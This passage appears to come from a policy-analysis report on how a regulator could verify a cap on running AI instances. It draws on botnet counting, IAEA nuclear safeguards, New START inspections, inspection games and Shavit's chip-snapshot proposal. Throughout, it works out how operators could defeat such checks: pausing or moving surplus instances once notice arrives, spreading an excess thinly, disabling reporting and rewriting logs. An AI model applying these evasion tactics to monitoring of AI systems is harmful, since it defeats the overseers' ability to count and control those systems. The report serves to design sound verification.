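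The gap between the daily and yearly figures is larger than in the earlier cases, partly because the study was long.

| What the researchers counted | At one time or on one day, on average | Over the whole study | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses in the delivery network's logs | 655 million a day | 1.2 billion in a year | 1.8 |
| Torpig machines | 48,532 at one time | 182,800 in ten days | 3.8 |
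| Addresses of Torpig machines | 179,866 a day | 1,247,642 in ten days | 6.9 |
| Addresses of open Ollama servers | 13,300 a day | 152,137 in a year | 11.5 |

Only part of this growth comes from changing addresses. More than a quarter of the Torpig machines became infected during the ten days, and many others were on for only part of that time.

Some addresses in a log belong to no active machine, because the sender of a message can put a false return address on it. In one week, GreyNoise, a company that monitors unsolicited internet traffic, recorded 242,666 new addresses that appeared to be in Hong Kong, nearly half of all the new addresses it saw. Completing a connection requires receiving a reply, and 99.7% of the Hong Kong addresses never completed one, so GreyNoise could not confirm that the traffic had come from them. Most of the server logs that Zander and colleagues used recorded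 only completed connections, and the researchers filtered the university's traffic to remove false addresses.

A reply to a scan is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that each address has its own machine. Richter and colleagues note that firewalls and some other devices reply for whole ranges of addresses.

### Instances seen from outside

Suppose an inspector watches the traffic of a data centre and records *A* different addresses. If the *N* instances inside use *k* addresses each on average, and each address serves *s* instances on average, the number of pairs of an instance and an address is both *N* × *k* and *A* × *s*. Therefore

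*N* = *A* × *s* ÷ *k*

The inspector knows only *A*. Suppose she records 1,000 addresses. If each address serves 50 instances and no instance changes its address, there are 50,000 instances, as many as in one facility of the invented register. If each address serves one instance and each instance uses ten addresses, there are 100 instances. The operator decides both *s* and *k* and can change them without changing the number of instances. Stone-Gross and colleagues could work out the ratio for Torpig only because they also had the machines' identifiers.

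A second list of addresses would not solve this. Suppose 1,000 instances are running and two websites each receive visits from 300 of them, independently of each other. About 90 instances will have visited both, and the two-list formula gives 300 × 300 ÷ 90 = 1,000. If the inspector can match visits only by address, and half of those 90 instances changed address between the two visits, she finds 45 matches and estimates 2,000. If all the instances share ten addresses, and both websites record the same ten, she estimates 10, which is the number of addresses rather than the number of instances.

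Richter and colleagues judged how many devices share an address by looking at the short descriptions of themselves that browsers send to websites. A wide variety of descriptions from one address suggests many devices, but instances of the same software would probably all send the same one. The volume of traffic isn't much help either, since one instance might work for an hour and send out a paragraph, while another streams video the whole time. Instances that exchange messages only within the building would not appear in any outside log.

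Network traces are more useful for finding sites. In the 2017 study, the nine lists missed roughly 30% of the addresses in use but very few of the blocks of 256 consecutive addresses. They included 6.3 million blocks, out of an estimated 6.4 to 6.7 million in use, because a block appears on a list if even one of its addresses does. Similarly, one instance sending a lot of traffic, among 50,000, could draw attention to an undeclared data centre. Traces could therefore supply another list of suspected sites to compare with the others. An operator could keep a site off that list by sending its traffic through another company's network.

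To count the instances themselves remotely, a regulator would need something like the Torpig reports, in which every machine regularly sent a lasting identifier to one server. The count would still miss instances that started and stopped between two reports. If reports were sent at fixed times twenty minutes apart, it would miss about 15% of instances if they ran for an hour on average, and 57% if they ran for ten minutes on average.

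The Torpig identifiers were also trustworthy because the criminals who designed the reports presumably wanted to know which machines they controlled and did not expect outsiders to count them. This reason would not apply under a cap, because an operator near its limit would know who was reading the reports and could run the extra instances with reporting switched off.

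## Random sampling of declared nuclear material by the IAEA

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, check that their uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. Plant operators count the material themselves. IAEA inspectors verify the operators' figures, and plan their checks on the assumption that an operator may be trying to deceive them.

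The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the procedure, which starts with the operator's list of items, such as cylinders of uranium or cans of plutonium powder, and the amount in each. Inspectors group similar items into strata, so that those in each stratum hold roughly equal amounts and suit the same instruments. The IAEA's standard for how large a loss to look for is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for normal manufacturing losses. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

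The agency then sets the probability of detecting a missing significant quantity, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%, and calculates how many items to check. Inspectors draw that many at random, measure them and compare the results with the declaration. The IAEA first treats a mismatch as a discrepancy that the operator may be able to explain, not as proof that someone took material.

### From a significant quantity to a sample size

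Let *N* be the number of items in a stratum, *d* the number the operator has falsified and *n* the number the inspectors check. To find the chance that they miss all *d*, take the falsified items one at a time. The inspectors leave *N* − *n* items unchecked, so the first falsified item is among those with probability (*N* − *n*) ÷ *N*. If it is, the second is also unchecked with probability (*N* − *n* − 1) ÷ (*N* − 1), and so on. The chance of missing them all is the product:

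(*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *d* + 1)/(*N* − *d* + 1)

If *d* is small compared with *N*, these fractions are nearly equal and the product is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *β*, the chance of failure that the agency will accept, and solving for *n* gives the IAEA's formula:

*n* ≈ *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

Inspectors round the result up. Since every later fraction is a little smaller than the first, the formula overstates the risk of missing everything and gives slightly more checks than needed. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr, shows that the exact calculation gives the same number of checks or up to three fewer in all cases relevant to safeguards.

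In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) applies the formula to a fuel factory with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of uranium. Someone who wants 1,500 kg has to empty 75 of them. To have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of the 75, inspectors need to check 470 items, or about 4% of the stock. In another example, there are 360 items of powder, each containing 0.375 kg of plutonium. Taking 8 kg means emptying only about 21 items, so inspectors have to check 48, or 13%.

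The formula works well for metal because a container can hold only a limited amount. Anyone taking 8 kg of plutonium from that powder would have to falsify at least 22 items. The calculation assumes that all items in a stratum hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) considers what happens when amounts vary and the operator empties as few items as possible. An operator who picks the fullest containers needs fewer of them, so a sample based on the average may be too small.

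### Visits to 400 facilities

An inspector could treat the 400 declared facilities in the invented register as a stratum, in which a facility is false if it runs more instances than its operator has declared. Suppose that she always recognises an excess when she visits, and that the operators cannot hide it before she arrives. The formula then gives these numbers of visits:

| Facilities that exceed their declarations | Visits for 20% | Visits for 50% | Visits for 90% |
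|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 14 | 44 |
| 5 | 18 | 52 | 148 |
| 1 | 80 | 200 | 360 |

In the 90% column, the exact calculation would save her one visit for 20 facilities or for five, and none for a single facility.

The rarer violations are, the more visits an inspector needs to detect one by random sampling. The size of the register matters much less. If 5% of facilities are in breach, she needs 44 visits for a register of 400 and 46 for a register of 4,000 to have the same chance of finding a violation.

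She cannot know in advance how many facilities are in breach, and the register gives her no minimum comparable to the 22 cans. If the models are small enough, one facility might hold the entire excess. Legislators could create a minimum by capping the number of instances per building, but she would have to verify that cap too.

### Selecting a false item and recognising it

An inspector may measure a false item and still accept it. If she recognises each false item she selects with probability *q*, any one of them has a chance of about *q* × *n*/*N* of giving the operator away. Her chance of detecting at least one is therefore about

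1 − (1 − *q* × *n*/*N*)^*d*

If 20 of the 400 facilities are in breach and an inspector has a 50% chance of recognising the excess on each visit to one of them, 44 visits give her about a 68% chance of detecting at least one breach, compared with 90% if she always recognised the excess. She would need 87 visits to get back to 90%. If only one facility is in breach, she would have only a 50% chance of detecting it even if she visited all 400.

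More visits help only if her failures are independent. In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann also allow for systematic errors, which affect every measurement in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operators' software falsifies all of her counting tool's readings, and a 50% chance that it falsifies none. Her 44 visits then give her about a 45% chance of detection, and no number of visits can raise it above 50%.

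Whether inspectors recognise a false declaration of nuclear material depends mainly on measurement error. They classify an item as false if their measurement differs from the declared value by more than three standard deviations of the measurement error (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*). With an instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 5%, they will recognise a half-empty container almost every time, one that is 15% short half the time, and one that is 5% short about 2% of the time.

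An operator can therefore falsify a few items heavily, so that inspectors are unlikely to select one, or many items slightly, so that each falsification is hard to detect. The IAEA calculates the detection probability across this range and reports the lowest value. The next table shows the same calculation for an excess of 200,000 instances, or 1% of the cap, assuming 44 visits and a hypothetical counting tool with a standard deviation of 5%.

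| Facilities sharing the excess | Extra instances in each | Chance of recognising the excess on a visit | Chance that 44 visits detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 (400%) | nearly 100% | 11% |
| 5 | 40,000 (80%) | nearly 100% | 44% |
| 20 | 10,000 (20%) | 80% | 84% |
| 40 | 5,000 (10%) | 18% | 55% |
| 100 | 2,000 (4%) | 2% | 17% |
| 400 | 500 (1%) | 0.3% | 12% |

The operators do best in the first and last rows of the table. The 12% in the last row is even less useful than it looks, because random error would give the inspector a 6% chance of at least one false alarm in 44 visits to honest operators.

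The IAEA uses up to three methods in the same stratum. Inspectors check many items quickly for missing contents, measure fewer with a better instrument, and use the most precise method on a handful. Data centre inspectors might similarly do a rough count at most sites and a complete audit at a few.

An operator could also take a little from each of several strata, but the 1982 manual includes a short proof that this doesn't help. Suppose the sample in each stratum would miss a diversion of the full amount with probability *β*. Taking a third of the amount from one stratum then goes unnoticed there with probability *β*^(1/3). The exponents for all the strata add up to 1, so the chance of escaping everywhere is *β* again. In one example, a diverter splits 1,500 kg over three strata. The chances of going unnoticed are 45%, 14% and 81%, but the chance of escaping in all three is only 4.9%. The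 manual also compares its plan with the best plan from game theory, in which the diverter and the inspector each anticipate the other. The sample sizes are almost the same, for example 479 items instead of 470.

The proof assumes that the number of falsified items rises in exact proportion to the amount taken, but containers come in whole numbers. Bevill and colleagues give an invented but realistic example in which a diverter exploits this. An enrichment plant has 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kg of uranium-235, and the inspectors check 44 of them. A significant quantity is 75 kg, so a diverter who uses only these cylinders has to tamper with at least two, and the inspectors have about a 16% chance of detecting this. If the diverter instead takes almost everything from one cylinder and makes up the rest from the plant's depleted uranium, the detection probability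 falls to 11.2%. The inspectors could restore it by checking more cylinders, but they would first have to consider that a diverter might combine the two materials.

### Inspections on an unpredictable date

The calculations so far have dealt with what inspectors check, but the timing of their visits also matters. The IAEA normally has to give a week's notice of a routine inspection, or at least 24 hours if the facility handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%. It may carry out some routine inspections without notice.

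IAEA inspectors periodically verify a plant's full inventory and visit in between to check that nobody has removed a large amount at once. In a random interim inspection, the agency chooses the date of such a visit at random. In a short-notice random inspection, the operator also learns the date only shortly before the inspectors arrive. The IAEA developed short-notice random inspections for fuel factories, where material arrives and leaves so often that an annual inventory check would miss most of it.

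A surprise inspection is of little use if the operator can write the declaration after hearing that inspectors are coming. Operators therefore send their figures regularly to a secure electronic "mailbox", before they know whether there will be an inspection. They also have to keep each item on site for an agreed time after declaring it, so that every item has some chance of being inspected.

Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, describe three field trials. At a General Electric fuel factory in the United States in 1989–90, inspectors came at two hours' notice, but the mailbox was not yet in place and the IAEA did not reach its goal of covering all the material that passed through. A Westinghouse factory used a mailbox in 1993, and inspectors made eight random visits in about six months. That trial largely succeeded, although a small percentage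 of items left the plant or went into production before inspectors could check them. In Sweden in 1995–96, inspectors reached the production area within 30 minutes. The Swedish report was very optimistic, but according to the same report, the inspectors lacked the resources for an adequate detection probability.

Random inspection dates help less against the theft of nuclear material if the thief can wait to see when the inspectors come. Sanborn and Lu compare two models of a store of spent fuel. In the first, by Canty and Avenhaus, inspectors choose four of twelve monthly dates at random, and the thief has to fix his date before the year begins. On average, the inspectors discover a theft sooner than they would with evenly spaced visits. In Sanborn's later model, the thief can wait, and this advantage disappears. If the inspectors draw lots each month and visit with a probability of one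 third, a thief who acts just after a visit has three months on average until the next one, the same as with fixed quarterly visits.

Both models assume that the fuel is still missing when the inspectors return. Random timing is much more valuable when an operator could remove the evidence before a scheduled visit. That is why the first formal scheme of this kind, agreed in 1983, covered enrichment plants. These plants use connected centrifuges, called cascades, to raise the share of uranium-235, and an operator could rearrange a plant licensed for reactor fuel to make weapons material. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls without warning, on average four to twelve times a year, depending on how long the rearrangement would take.

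Experts who met at the IAEA in 1991 supported the principle of random inspection but worried about keeping the plans secret, about the effect on inspectors' morale, and about what to report on a plant that had not been selected.

### The dispute over the detection goals

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued that the goal was wrong for the most dangerous materials, so a sampling plan could meet it exactly and still be inadequate. He drew on earlier work by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which had concluded that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. The group estimated that a technically advanced state could make a small bomb from 1 kg of plutonium and one as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb from about 3 kg.

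Lowering the significant quantity would increase the number of checks. In the manual's example of 360 items of plutonium powder, lowering it from 8 kg to 1 kg raises the sample from 48 items to 243.

Cochran's second complaint was that the IAEA allowed itself too much time to detect a diversion. It estimated that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. He found this reasonable, since Los Alamos had needed nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. But the agency's goal was to detect a diversion of such material within a month, by which time the bomb parts could be ready. He added that even detection within ten days would leave too little time for diplomacy.

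He also wrote that the agency missed its own timeliness goals because limited resources and resistance from member countries kept it from inspecting often enough. He thought that at large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, measurement error alone could hide a significant quantity within about a month.

The IAEA presents its goals as more modest than Cochran's standard. An advisory group proposed the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them as such. In its glossary, the IAEA says it cannot give absolute assurance and seeks to give "credible assurances" instead. It expects the risk of early detection to deter states, but concedes that deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify. It has also moved away from uniform rules for each type of plant. It now analyses how each country could acquire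 weapons material and sets its targets accordingly.

Cochran's argument about time is hard to answer for weapon-ready metal, since one successful diversion may be enough for a bomb. The agency's reliance on deterrence is more persuasive for materials that need months of further processing, because inspectors then have several chances to notice a diversion.

A breach of a cap on digital minds would usually resemble the second case. An operator profits from extra instances only while they run, so the risk of discovery grows with each round of inspections. If one facility out of 400 stays permanently over its declaration, a round of 44 random visits has an 11% chance of finding it, but ten separate rounds have a 69% chance. A regulator that could tolerate a breach for some time could accept a much lower detection probability per round than the IAEA needs for plutonium. It would need a stricter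 goal if it considered even a brief excess a serious harm, for example because the extra instances might suffer.

### An excess that can stop

These calculations all assume that a violation is visible when the inspector looks. To hide a theft of plutonium, an operator has to replace the missing material with other plutonium. One way to do this is what the IAEA calls "borrowing", in which a plant brings in material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Inspectors counter it by visiting both plants at the same time or by giving too little notice for the transfer.

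Under a cap on instances, the inspector looks for an excess instead of a shortage. An operator can hide an excess without borrowing anything, by pausing the extra instances until the inspector leaves or by moving them to another site.

Nuclear inspectors face a milder form of this problem when they look for undeclared activity rather than missing material. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who warned that an enrichment plant could process undeclared uranium after the inspectors' monthly visit. The IAEA could not verify the plant's true capacity, so the operator could declare less than the plant could produce.

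For such cases, the IAEA considers how long evidence of an event remains detectable, which it calls the persistence time. If inspectors arrive at random moments, *λ* times a year on average, and the evidence lasts for *τ* years, the chance that at least one visit falls within that period is

1 − e^(−*λτ*)

With twelve random visits a year, the upper end of the range for centrifuge halls, inspectors have a 63% chance of arriving while evidence still exists if it lasts a month, 3% if it lasts a day and 0.1% if it lasts an hour.

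Enrichment plants suit this method because rearranging the centrifuges takes time and enrichment leaves traces. Tiny particles of uranium escape and settle on surfaces, where inspectors collect them with swabs. Inspectors can use these particles to find out what a plant made even after production has stopped. According to Miller, confidence in the IAEA's ability to detect secret production of weapons-grade uranium improved dramatically after it introduced swab sampling in 1995.

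Suppose the 20 facilities in breach run their extra instances for only eight hours a day, and the inspector arrives at random hours without warning. Each visit to one of these facilities then has a one-in-three chance of catching the excess, and her chance of catching at least one breach in 44 visits falls from 90% to about 53%. If she gives two hours' notice, as in the American trials, the operators can pause the extra instances and her chance falls to zero. The 30 minutes that inspectors needed to reach the production area in Sweden would also give operators far more time than they need to do this.

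A mailbox would not solve this, because it stops operators from changing their figures after they learn of a visit, but these operators would change the number of running instances to match the figures. A requirement to keep declared items available for inspection would also be hard to apply. If instances run for an hour on average, as in the earlier examples, new ones would replace about 39% of those on an honest list within half an hour. The inspector would find the right total but many identifiers that were not on the list, and she would find the same at a dishonest facility that had paused its extra instances when she arrived.

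To tell the two apart, she would need a trace that remains after the instances are gone, as uranium dust remains after an enrichment run. The operator's log is one such trace, but the operator can edit it. A more reliable trace would have to come from a device that the operator doesn't control and that was recording before she arrived.

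## A fixed quota of inspections: the New START treaty

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia came into force on 5 February 2011. From 2018, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, roughly the nuclear warheads mounted on its long-range missiles plus an allowance for its bombers. Each country could check the other's figure with up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The inspectors were looking for a surplus, as a regulator enforcing a cap on instances would.

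The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists two further limits: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The second limit kept either side from holding a large stock of empty launchers that it could fill in a crisis. A cap on running instances would leave a similar gap if operators could keep unlimited idle accelerators.

The negotiators also had to choose a unit. They counted every warhead on a missile but only one for each heavy bomber, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally keeps weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count. Warheads in storage did not count, just as paused instances would not count under a cap on running ones.

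### Tags, notifications and visits

The two governments exchanged data on the number, type and location of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and on how many warheads each deployed missile carried. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* required the owner to apply the identifier with its own technology and never change it. If a missile travelled in a launch canister, the owner marked the missile's first stage and the canister. Once the missile was deployed, the identifier also had to appear on or near the launcher.

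Notifications kept the data current. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, and report again when it arrived, which helped American satellites track it. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a US government fact sheet, adds that each side had to report every time it put a missile into a launcher or took one out. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 1,800 notifications in the first year, or about five a day.

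Inspectors therefore arrived with a list of what they should find. A missile with an unlisted number would have been evidence of a violation, even if they had counted nothing else.

Ten of the 18 annual inspections were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The other eight were "Type Two" visits to sites with only non-deployed equipment, such as storage depots. The inspectors flew to an agreed point of entry and named the site within four hours of landing. If they went on to a second site during the same trip, the host had up to 24 hours to take them there. Before they arrived, the host had to restrict the containers, canisters and vehicles at the site. The restrictions did not cover roads between separate parts of a facility, so a missile on such a road was exempt until it reached the site.

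On a Type One visit to a missile base, inspectors chose one deployed missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them. The host could use a neutron detector to show that an object on the missile was not nuclear. The inspectors also read the identifiers of the chosen missile and of every non-deployed missile at the site.

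Neither side had to trust the other's detector. Whichever side supplied it, the other could take it partly apart beforehand. If the host supplied it, it stayed between visits in a container sealed by the inspecting side. The host took all the photographs. An inspector's software for counting instances would raise the same suspicions. The operator might fear that the software would copy the model, and the inspector might fear that the operator had altered the software.

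Suppose a country has 700 deployed missiles and has put one extra warhead on each of 35, which takes it 2.3% over the warhead cap. If inspectors choose ten missiles at random each year, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 35 in a given year, and about a 99% chance over nine years if the extra warheads stay in place. The actual odds would have differed, because inspectors had to choose a base before they chose a missile, and some of their visits went to bombers.

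### Fifteen years of New START

Critics thought the checks were weaker than under START I, the 1991 treaty, which allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* replies that each Type One visit combined two of the older kinds of inspection, a check of the declared data and a warhead count. Counted that way, New START's ten double visits and eight single ones also make 28. The paper adds that Russia had far fewer sites left to inspect.

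The Heritage Foundation's *New START* also objects that the new treaty ended continuous monitoring of mobile missile production and substantially reduced data exchanges and notifications. Counting the visits differently doesn't answer this objection, because a visit to a base doesn't show what left a factory the week before. The 48-hour notice filled part of the gap, but the United States relied on Russia to send it.

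Both countries used all 18 inspections in the first year. In the second, the United States had completed 14 and Russia 12 by October 2012, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, an official tally. The news site buzb.uz reports more than 300 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications over ten years. The maximum for nine full years was 324 inspections, so the two sides must have used nearly all their permitted inspections before the pandemic.

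Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus and never resumed. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused. In January 2023, the US State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty because it was blocking inspections and would not meet in the commission that handled disputes. Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty.

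In September 2025, Russia proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it ended. The Arms Control Association says the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026) reports that President Trump called that day for a new treaty instead of an extension and said the old one was being "grossly violated".

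Axios reported that negotiators had discussed observing the limits anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that neither president had agreed to this, and that Axios did not report whether there would be any verification. The White House press secretary said "Not to my knowledge" when asked whether there was a temporary deal, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits that month, and the association's overview of the treaty, last reviewed in April, mentions no replacement.

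The treaty had a cap but no inspections for its last six years. A national regulator could send the police to a data centre that refused entry, but an international cap on digital minds would depend, as New START did, on each government's continuing consent.

### When to use a limited number of visits

A quota lets the inspected side count visits and work out how many remain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, START I allowed each side 15 inspections a year to check declared data and suspect sites, with at most two at any one facility. The staff of a base that had been inspected twice by May knew that it would have no more inspections of that kind until the next year.

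Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied how to spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed time. His work for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was an early inspection game, a mathematical model in which an inspector and a possible violator each choose the best response to the other. *Inspection games in arms control*, a history of the field, describes a later phase on nuclear material accounting, the basis of the IAEA's work.

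In Dresher's game, an inspector can make *m* visits over *n* periods. The violator may break the rules once, in a period of his choice, or not at all. He sees each visit as it happens, but in each period both sides must decide before either knows what the other will do. An inspector who visits during the violation always detects it, and one who comes later finds nothing. The inspector scores +1 for a caught violation, −1 for an uncaught one and 0 if there is none, and the violator scores the opposite.

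With two periods and one visit, everything depends on what the two sides do in the first period:

| Inspector's score | Violator waits | Violator acts now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits now | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

If she visits and he waits, she has no visits left, so he can safely act in the second period. If both wait, she will certainly visit in the second period, so he obeys the rules and the score is 0.

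Let *p* be the probability that she visits first. If he acts at once, her average score is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If he waits, it is −*p*. He will choose whichever is worse for her, so she does best when the two are equal:

2*p* − 1 = −*p*, so *p* = 1/3

Her average score is then −1/3. A similar calculation shows that the violator should act in the first period with probability 1/3. If both play this way, she catches him one time in nine, he gets away with a violation four times in nine, and he never breaks the rules the other four times.

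A predictable schedule is much worse for her. If he knows which period she always visits in, he acts in the other, and she scores −1. Even choosing the period by a fair coin toss gives her only −1/2, because he will wait and then act freely if she has already used her visit. She should usually save the visit, since he has to take it into account while she still has it.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the game for any penalty. Suppose a violator who is caught loses *b* times what he would have gained by succeeding, and the inspector gains what he loses. With two periods and one visit, she should visit in the first period with probability 1 ÷ (2 + *b*), and her score is −1 ÷ (2 + *b*). If *b* rises from 1 to 8, the probability falls from 1/3 to 1/10 and her score improves from −0.33 to −0.1. A small risk of an early visit then deters an early violation, so she can almost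 always save her visit for the second period.

For longer games, let C(*n*, *i*) be the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. The inspector's score is

−C(*n* − 1, *m*) ÷ [C(*n*, 0) × *b*^*m* + C(*n*, 1) × *b*^(*m* − 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

The table applies this to a year of twelve monthly periods.

| Visits a year | Chance of a visit in the first month, *b* = 1 | Inspector's score, *b* = 1 | Inspector's score, *b* = 5 |
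|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | −0.85 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 15% | −0.70 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 29% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 41% | −0.18 | −0.003 |

Four visits with the higher penalty do better than six with the lower one.

However, these scores treat catching a violator as a success for the inspector. Most regulators would prefer that nobody broke the rules, and von Stengel also covers this case. Suppose a caught violation lowers the inspector's score by half as much as an uncaught one. In the two-period game, the violator breaks the rules in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's score is −2/3, however heavy the penalty. A heavier penalty reduces the violator's gain but also leads the inspector to visit early less often, and the two effects cancel out for her.

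She can avoid this by committing in advance to a random schedule. In von Stengel's analysis, the violator then obeys the rules while she has visits left. In the two-period game, her score improves to −1/3 if *b* is 1 and to −1/10 if *b* is 8. The commitment has to be binding, because once he is obeying the rules she would rather save her visit. A regulator could publish the odds of a visit in each period and let an independent body draw the dates, which would stay secret.

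An operator could exceed a cap many times. Von Stengel shows that the inspector's best probability of inspecting stays the same however many violations the other side plans, as long as each penalty is proportional to the gain at stake. The inspector doesn't need to know whether earlier violations have gone undetected.

### Violations that last an hour

Dresher assumed that a later visit finds nothing. This fits instances better than missiles, because extra instances may be gone within an hour. An overloaded missile usually stays overloaded until a crew removes a warhead, so an inspector who misses it this month may find it next month.

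The relevant period for instances is therefore closer to an hour than a month. Suppose one data centre receives 18 one-hour visits a year, at random and without warning. A year has 8,760 hours, so an operator that runs an excess for one chosen hour has a 1 in 487 chance of meeting an inspector. To make the excess unprofitable on average, the fine would have to be about 486 times the gain from that hour. If the 18 visits had to cover all 400 facilities in the invented register, the fine would have to be about 195,000 times the gain.

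An operator that stays over its limit all year runs a higher, but still low, risk of being caught. If the inspector visits 18 different facilities out of 400, she has a 4.5% chance of visiting any particular one.

### Between notice and arrival

These odds also assume that the operator cannot react once it knows a visit is coming. Under New START, the host could have a day between learning which site the inspectors had chosen and taking them there. But moving a missile requires a heavy vehicle, satellites may detect the missile on the road, and its number must match the list wherever it is next found.

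An instance can move much faster. The larger of Shiller's two example language models has 405 billion parameters, so at one byte each, its file is 405 gigabytes. A network link carrying 100 gigabits a second can transfer it in about 32 seconds. If the destination already has the file, the operator needs to send only the instance's own memory. The operator can also pause the instance instead of moving it.

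Identifiers are also less useful for counting digital minds. Under New START, each country tagged its own missiles, but this mattered little because an inspector would still have seen two missiles if both had the same number. Two instances with the same number look like one entry in a log, and the inspector has no separate physical objects to count.

One remedy would be to freeze the operator's records when it receives notice, much as New START restricted vehicles at a chosen site. The freeze would have to cover only the logs, because freezing the instances would interrupt every customer. The inspector could then ask for the state of the facility at a moment before the notice, such as 15:07 on the previous day, so pausing instances after the notice would no longer help the operator. To stop the operator from rewriting the log, the regulator could require it to submit a digital fingerprint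 of the log every minute. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and almost any change to the file gives a different code.

This would prove that the operator had not changed its log since the fingerprint, but not that the log was true, because the operator could have left out its extra instances from the start. The freeze also needs a rule for instances in transit, or it would have the same gap as the treaty's exemption for missiles on connecting roads. For example, each instance could count at the sending facility until the receiving one confirms its arrival.

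A second remedy is to visit several facilities at once, as the IAEA does to prevent borrowing. But the operator can still move instances to the facilities that nobody is visiting. Suppose one company runs all 400 facilities, each has 500 extra instances, and inspectors arrive at 18 of them together. The company has to move 9,000 instances to the other 382, or about 24 each, which is hard to notice among 50,000. The inspectors would also use up the year's quota in a day, and the company would know that no more inspections were coming until the next year.

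Visiting all 400 facilities at the same time would prevent operators from moving instances between them, but not from moving instances to undeclared sites or pausing them. An operator that pauses its extra instances loses the income from them while the inspectors are there. With 18 one-day visits a year to each facility, the operator would lose about 5% of what those instances earn.

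## Proposals to inspect AI chips by random sample

An operator that expects an inspection can pause its extra instances beforehand. If every accelerator kept a record that the operator could not alter, an inspector could still find out what had been running the day before. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an inspection scheme based on such records. Chinchilla is a language model built by the AI company DeepMind.

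Shavit wanted governments to be able to check that nobody had trained a large AI model in breach of an agreed rule. He was not trying to count digital minds. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and for the largest models it takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators running for weeks or months. Permitted and forbidden training use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so an inspector can learn very little by walking through the building.

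### A record on every chip

In Shavit's scheme, each accelerator stops briefly at random moments and saves a copy of the weights in its memory to the operator's storage. The timing must be random because an operator that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, calculates a digital fingerprint of the copy. It then either stores the fingerprint in memory that only the firmware can write to or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.

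An inspector then picks accelerators at random from a directory of owners. She examines each one in the data centre or at a neutral site that the operator ships it to. She checks the serial number to confirm that this is the right accelerator and that the operator has not secretly sold it. She then reads the fingerprints and looks for physical signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but he expects most such attacks to leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide.

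Inspectors cannot tell from a fingerprint whether the training broke a rule. To let them check, the operator has to produce the copied weights and a full record of the training run, including the training data in the order it was used, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then rerun short stretches they choose from this record to see whether one intermediate version leads to the next. The results match only approximately, because of small random differences in the hardware.

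This test is the least proven part of the scheme. Researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier test of this kind, and Shavit leaves the design of a reliable one as an open problem. He suggests that operators could commit to their data and settings before training starts, and that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. If the test works, inspectors need to catch only one accelerator from a forbidden run, because the operator must account for the whole run once they find a single snapshot from it.

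### Shavit's equation

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of accelerators, *s*, that inspectors have to check in each monitoring period. It is easier to read in two steps:

*q* = (*H* ÷ (*a* × *T* × *C*)) × (1 − e^(−*f* × *T*ₘ))

*s* ≥ (log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)) × (*T*ₘ ÷ *T*)

- *p* is the detection probability that the inspectors want.
- *H* is the number of operations in a training run large enough for the rule to cover.
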